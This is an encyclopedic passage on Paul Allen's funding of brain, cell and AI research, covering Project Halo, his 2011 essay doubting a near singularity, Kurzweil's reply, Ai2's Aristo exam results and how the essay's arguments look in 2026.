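Many neuroscientists welcomed the project in 2003. Huda Akil, the president of the Society for Neuroscience, called it "really badly needed" (Choi, *Scientists welcome billionaire's brain project*). Others asked why Allen was building a new institute instead of funding an existing one, and how useful the data would be. Some suspected that a founder of Microsoft had a hidden business motive, perhaps patents that might lead to an Alzheimer's drug. Jones told Xconomy that scientists are supposed to be skeptical and that the institute needed to deliver results. Releasing the data for free largely ended the suspicion about Allen's motives, and other laboratories' use of the atlas resolved much of the doubt about its value.

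A harder objection is that a catalog of the brain's parts does not explain how the brain works. Defenders reply that good catalogs help other people form better hypotheses. Bradley Voytek, a neuroscientist in San Francisco, used software to compare the atlas with terms that appeared together in the scientific literature. Herper reports in *Inside Paul Allen’s Quest To Reverse Engineer The Brain* that this produced about 800 testable ideas and identified two brain areas that serotonin researchers seemed to have neglected. The ideas are a real benefit, but someone still has to test them, and a lack of ideas may not have been what limited progress. Koch acknowledged to Timmerman that brain science would probably develop like cosmology, where each advance reveals more to explore. Allen used a similar argument to explain why he thought superhuman AI was far off.

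The institute has succeeded in supplying research tools, but it has not yet produced the cures Allen also hoped for. Philanthropy Roundtable's reviewer warned that practical treatments might take decades.

### Cells, telescopes and Ebola

In December 2014, the Allen Institute announced that Allen was putting $100 million into applying the same approach to cells. The new Allen Institute for Cell Science shares cell lines, microscope images and computer models, including a 2019 model of a human stem cell dividing. The cell and brain institutes became divisions of a single Allen Institute.

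The Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, which he launched in March 2016, supports scientists at other institutions whose ideas are too risky for most funders. Its Allen Distinguished Investigator awards typically pay $1.5 million over three years to one scientist or a small team. Larger grants had set up four research centers by 2021, according to his estate's page *Allen Institutes*. Cosmic Log's *Paul Allen boosts bioscience in Science* (2016) describes an editorial for Science in which Allen argued that biology could now flourish as computing had after 1975.

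Allen also funded science far removed from brain research. The astronomer Carl Sagan persuaded him in the 1990s to support the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilizations. Shaw puts Allen's gifts to the search at $25 million, and the Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in California, is named after him. In 2010 his foundation gave $26 million to Washington State University, where he had studied, for a school of global animal health that works on diseases that pass from animals to people. In October 2014 he pledged at least $100 million to fight the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

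### Was he generous?

According to HistoryLink, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in The New York Times Magazine in December 2006 that Allen had given away about 5% of his wealth and Gates 35%. The figure for Allen looks right. He had given away more than $700 million by 2003, according to his institute, and close to $1 billion by 2009. Forbes put his fortune at more than $16 billion in 2008, and 5% of that is about $800 million.

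In 2010 Allen signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give or leave at least half their fortunes to charity. He gave $372.6 million in 2011, more than any other living American. By his death he had given more than $2 billion, equal to about a tenth of the $20.3 billion he left. This was well above the earlier 5%, but still far below the share Singer had credited to Gates.

Since the pledge counts bequests, whether Allen kept it depends mostly on his estate. Half of $20.3 billion is about $10 billion. The art auction and the launch of the Fund for Science and Technology account for at most $4.6 billion, or less if some of the art money went into the Fund. The sale of his two sports teams would more than cover the rest if the estate gives away the proceeds.

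### The Fund for Science and Technology

On September 3, 2026, the Fund announced $95 million, about 3% of its founding gift, for AI BioDesign, a project to design biological molecules that do not exist in nature. The Allen Institute will get $46.1 million, the University of Washington $43.8 million and Fred Hutch Cancer Center $4.7 million (Clarridge, 2026, *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology*). The project will run for at least five years. Its scientific directors are David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and the geneticist Jay Shendure.

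AI models will generate designs, scientists will build and test them in large numbers, and the results will improve the models' next round of designs. As with the atlases, the partners plan to share their data and tools openly. The atlas team worked through a list of genes, but in this project the AI models will help determine which data to collect next, as Rui Costa, the Allen Institute's president, explains in UW Medicine's *AI BioDesign project aims to adapt nature’s design rules* (2026). The first goals include proteins that bind to disease targets, switches that turn genes on or off, and tools that destroy or stabilize chosen proteins.

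## His interest in artificial intelligence and his doubts about a near singularity

Allen came to artificial intelligence through books. He read science fiction avidly as a boy, and his father helped run the University of Washington's libraries. As an adult he wondered how to encode the knowledge in books so that a machine could answer questions from it. In his memoir he called this machine a "Digital Aristotle", an "easy-to-use, all-encompassing knowledge storehouse" (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019, *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*).

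Allen's Digital Aristotle was named after a philosopher who knew much of the science of his day and could also teach it. It was meant to tutor students and help scientists with fields outside their own. It would work out new answers and explain them, whereas a search engine could find only answers that someone had already written down.

### Project Halo

Allen had gathered researchers to work on the idea by 2001, according to Xconomy's *Paul Allen Hires Oren Etzioni for New Artificial Intelligence Push*. Vulcan funded the work and called it Project Halo. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* dates the initial pilot study to October 2002. Vulcan hired three teams: the German company Ontoprise; Cycorp, a Texas company that had spent years encoding everyday knowledge; and a group led by the research institute SRI International, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin.

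All three had four months to turn the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into logical rules. The pages covered part of the syllabus for the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Under one of SRI's rules, if a dissolved substance is a strong electrolyte, the concentration of its ions is as high as it can be. Under another, strong bases are strong electrolytes. Given that sodium hydroxide is a strong base, the program could infer that it is a strong electrolyte, give the concentration of its ions, and list these steps as its explanation.

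Vulcan put the finished systems on its own servers and released 100 new exam questions. The programs didn't have to read English. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that no translation gave away extra information. Three chemistry professors then graded the answers and, separately, the explanations.

Most of the graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, on which the average student scored 2.82. SRI's system scored slightly higher than Ontoprise's, and Ontoprise's slightly higher than Cycorp's, which had a knowledge base about a hundred times larger than either of the others. The explanations scored lower, and some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages. None of the systems could explain how the subscript 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of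 the formula, because they had the relevant facts but no method for working out the difference.

Vulcan was pleased with these scores because it had privately set a high standard to expose the technology's weaknesses. Cost was a bigger problem, as each team had spent about $10,000 a page, or some $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, and keeping a Digital Aristotle up to date would be unaffordable. The medical database MEDLINE was then adding 2,000 publications a day, and encoding a single page of each would have cost $20 million daily.

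Part of the expense came from the specialist engineers who wrote the rules. Mark Greaves, who joined Halo in 2005 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led an effort to do without these engineers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the result, AURA, which let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter the knowledge themselves. But people still had to go through the textbooks and enter what they found.

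### "The Singularity Isn't Near"

In October 2011 Allen and Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review in response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that by about 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence combined. Futurists call this point the singularity because they think no one can foresee what would follow it. Kurzweil based his date on his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially.

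Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). Their first objection was that Kurzweil's law simply extended past progress into the future and was not a law of nature. Such "laws", they wrote, "work until they don't" (reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

They then argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because it would only run existing software faster. A singularity would need much smarter software. The rest of the essay depends on their claim that writing such software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, of which researchers were "just scraping the surface".

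*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, AI Impacts' outline of the argument, distinguishes three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to be slow.

Allen and Greaves argued that understanding the brain would be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge to describe it, their theories grow more complicated, and they have to revise what they thought they knew. Each advance in brain science therefore makes the next one harder, whereas Kurzweil predicted that progress would accelerate. Allen and Greaves thought the slowdown would eventually end, since the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys the laws of physics. Until then, progress would depend on new theories, whose timing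 cannot be predicted.

Copying the brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

Attempts to build intelligence from scratch had so far produced only narrow programs. One that played excellent chess could not use that skill in other games, and a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Children acquire general knowledge first and then specialize, but AI researchers had tried the reverse, building narrow expert systems in the hope of combining them into a general one.

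That is a fair description of Project Halo, which Allen had been funding for a decade. He had also paid for eight years of brain mapping. Much of the essay's pessimism probably came from watching these two projects, and both gave him good reason for it. He had less experience with systems that learn from large amounts of data.

Allen and Greaves ended by predicting that at the end of the century people would "still be wondering if the singularity is near". AI Impacts thought they had given too little evidence for this. Slow progress can still reach a distant goal by 2045, and no one can tell whether it will without measuring both the speed of progress and the distance to the goal.

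### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on October 19, complaining in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had borrowed the title of his book but apparently had not read it.

Kurzweil replied to the first objection that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of unpredictable events. No one can say where a particular molecule of gas will go, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He thought the same was true of engineers and the price of computing. The comparison is weak, because physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and no one has derived Kurzweil's trend from anything. His better answer was that the trend can continue after one method reaches its limit. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they switched to another technology and computers kept improving.

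Kurzweil also thought Allen had exaggerated the brain's complexity. If every structure in the brain had its own unique design, he argued, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome holds the brain's whole design in only tens of millions, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. This limits how much evolution had to specify, but even a short design can be very hard to work out from the finished brain, so Kurzweil's figure is of little use in estimating how long neuroscientists will need.

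Others disputed the assumption that anyone has to understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanners were improving exponentially and would eventually record a brain in enough detail for a computer to simulate it. He said the simulation would think even if no one knew how. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument with their bird analogy. Kurzweil agreed with them on this point, writing that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain without understanding how it processes information. The economist Robin Hanson noted this concession in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*.

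Cannon expected scanners to record the brain's activity as well as its structure, which would answer the objection about the bird if it worked. Progress has been slow, and by 2025 the Allen Institute and its partners had recorded both for only one cubic millimeter of mouse brain. There are, however, other ways to build something without understanding it.

### Ai2 and its exam-taking program

Allen continued to fund AI despite his doubts about a near singularity. In 2013 he hired Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, to lead the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now known as Ai2. The nonprofit opened the following year and was modeled on Allen's brain institute. Etzioni told Xconomy that he wanted programs that "really know something". IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at Jeopardy! in 2011, but people joked that it didn't know it had won. Etzioni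 said Allen was as passionate about these questions as he was.

One use Allen had in mind was a medical assistant that kept up with all the literature. He said encoding a small number of facts would not be enough, because people were producing so much knowledge that computers needed a way to take it in on a large scale. Halo's original method, which cost $10,000 a page, was too expensive for that.

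Ai2's Aristo project began in 2014 with elementary-school science. The first version scored well below 50% on fourth-grade multiple-choice tests. In 2015 Aristo reached 73.5% on a fourth-grade test, and Etzioni guessed that the eighth-grade level would take five more years. In 2016 the best AI system still got only 59.3% on an eighth-grade exam.

In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported that Aristo had correctly answered 109 of the 119 eighth-grade questions in their test set (91.6%). The questions came from New York State's Regents exams, and Aristo had not seen them before. It also scored more than 83% on twelfth-grade questions. Unlike the Halo systems, it received every question in the examiners' original English.

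Aristo combined eight question-answering programs, or solvers. Some searched a collection of texts for a sentence that stated the answer. Others connected facts that software had extracted from text, which was closer to Halo's approach. But most of the score came from two solvers built on language models, BERT from Google and RoBERTa from Facebook. The models had learned statistical patterns of language from huge amounts of text, mostly by predicting missing words. Ai2 had helped start this line of work with its own model, ELMo, in 2018.

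For each question, Aristo retrieved relevant sentences. It gave the language model those sentences, the question and one of the possible answers, and the model returned a score. After repeating this for every option, Aristo chose the one with the highest score. Ai2's researchers had trained the models on general reading-comprehension questions and then on science questions with known answers. They did not have to write out the science as logical rules.

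The headline score covers only about a quarter of the eighth-grade test, because Clark and colleagues left out questions with diagrams and questions that required a written answer. The result on the remaining questions looks solid. A version of Aristo given only the answer options got 38% across all the tests, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers added four wrong options to each question, chosen to mislead Aristo, its scores fell by about 10%.

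Clark and colleagues also looked at 30 of Aristo's mistakes. In 17 of them, Aristo had found no sentence that supported the right answer. It had found good evidence and still chosen wrongly in only four. For instance, it picked astronomical units for the distance to other solar systems, though it had retrieved a sentence saying that people often measure distances to stars in light-years. Clark and colleagues saw signs of some kind of reasoning, but they did not claim that Aristo reasoned as a person would.

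Allen died in October 2018, before these results. That February he had committed $125 million over three years to Ai2, which used part of it for Project Alexandria, an effort to give machines common sense. He and Greaves had used the example of the tightrope walker to illustrate that machines lacked it.

Ai2 has since moved from exams to building language models. It released the first of its OLMo models in 2024, and it publishes their training data and code along with the finished models, while most companies keep at least their training data secret. This follows the brain institute's practice of giving away its atlases, and it lets outsiders study how training produces a model's behavior. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together committed $152 million to an Ai2 project that builds open models for scientists, so Ai2 no longer relies on Allen's money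 alone. Ali Farhadi, who became chief executive in 2023, left in 2026.

### What Allen said about AI's future

Allen hoped AI would be useful long before it was superhuman. In 2015 he said that he wanted a smart assistant and that self-awareness in machines was "a long, long ways away".

The directors of Allen's institutes disagreed about the risks of AI. Etzioni publicly dismissed fears that superintelligent machines would threaten humanity, while Christof Koch, the brain institute's chief scientist, took the danger seriously. Neither was speaking for Allen, who seems to have left no public statement on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. This is a guess, but he may have thought the question premature because he believed superhuman AI was far off.

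### The essay's argument in late 2026

The claim that smarter software requires an understanding of human cognition has held up worst. Developers created language models by training large networks on large amounts of data, without having to know how people think or even how the finished models work. Cannon was right that people could create intelligence without understanding it, but wrong about how it would happen. Allen and Greaves had expected the AI route to need "some new Nobel-quality theories". The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work behind today's neural networks, but most of that work dated from the 1980s.

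Allen and Greaves were partly right about hardware. Running 2011 software on 2026 chips would not produce a modern AI model, and researchers had to invent new network designs. But the two men treated hardware and software as separate problems. When a program learns from data, more computing power allows more training, which improves the software.

They were also right that the Law of Accelerating Returns is only an extrapolation. It could still fail, though it hasn't so far. AI developers moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for AI, much as Kurzweil said engineers would when an older technology reached its limits.

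The complexity brake still looks like a good description of neuroscience. The Allen Institute's cell-type atlas, for example, left researchers with thousands of clusters of cells to explain. The difficulty of understanding the brain has not slowed AI, however. The complexity brake may matter more for controlling AI than for building it, because researchers now have to study trained models much as biologists study brains, and both are only partly understood.

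AI has largely lost the narrowness that Allen and Greaves complained of. One model can now write software, discuss a medical case and explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 final answers right. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, while the model's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Such a model does much of what Allen wanted from a Digital Aristotle, and each answer costs a tiny fraction of what Halo spent to encode a page.

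AI has not yet reached a singularity. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stop after their first attempt and had trouble identifying which findings mattered. These weaknesses would not have surprised Allen and Greaves, who had listed self-reflection among the abilities that AI researchers were only beginning to understand.

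Still, AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, and Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is 19 years away. Allen and Greaves expected it to come after the end of the century, mainly because they thought AI depended on a theory of the mind. Without that premise, their essay gives little reason to expect so long a delay, though Kurzweil's date could still be wrong.
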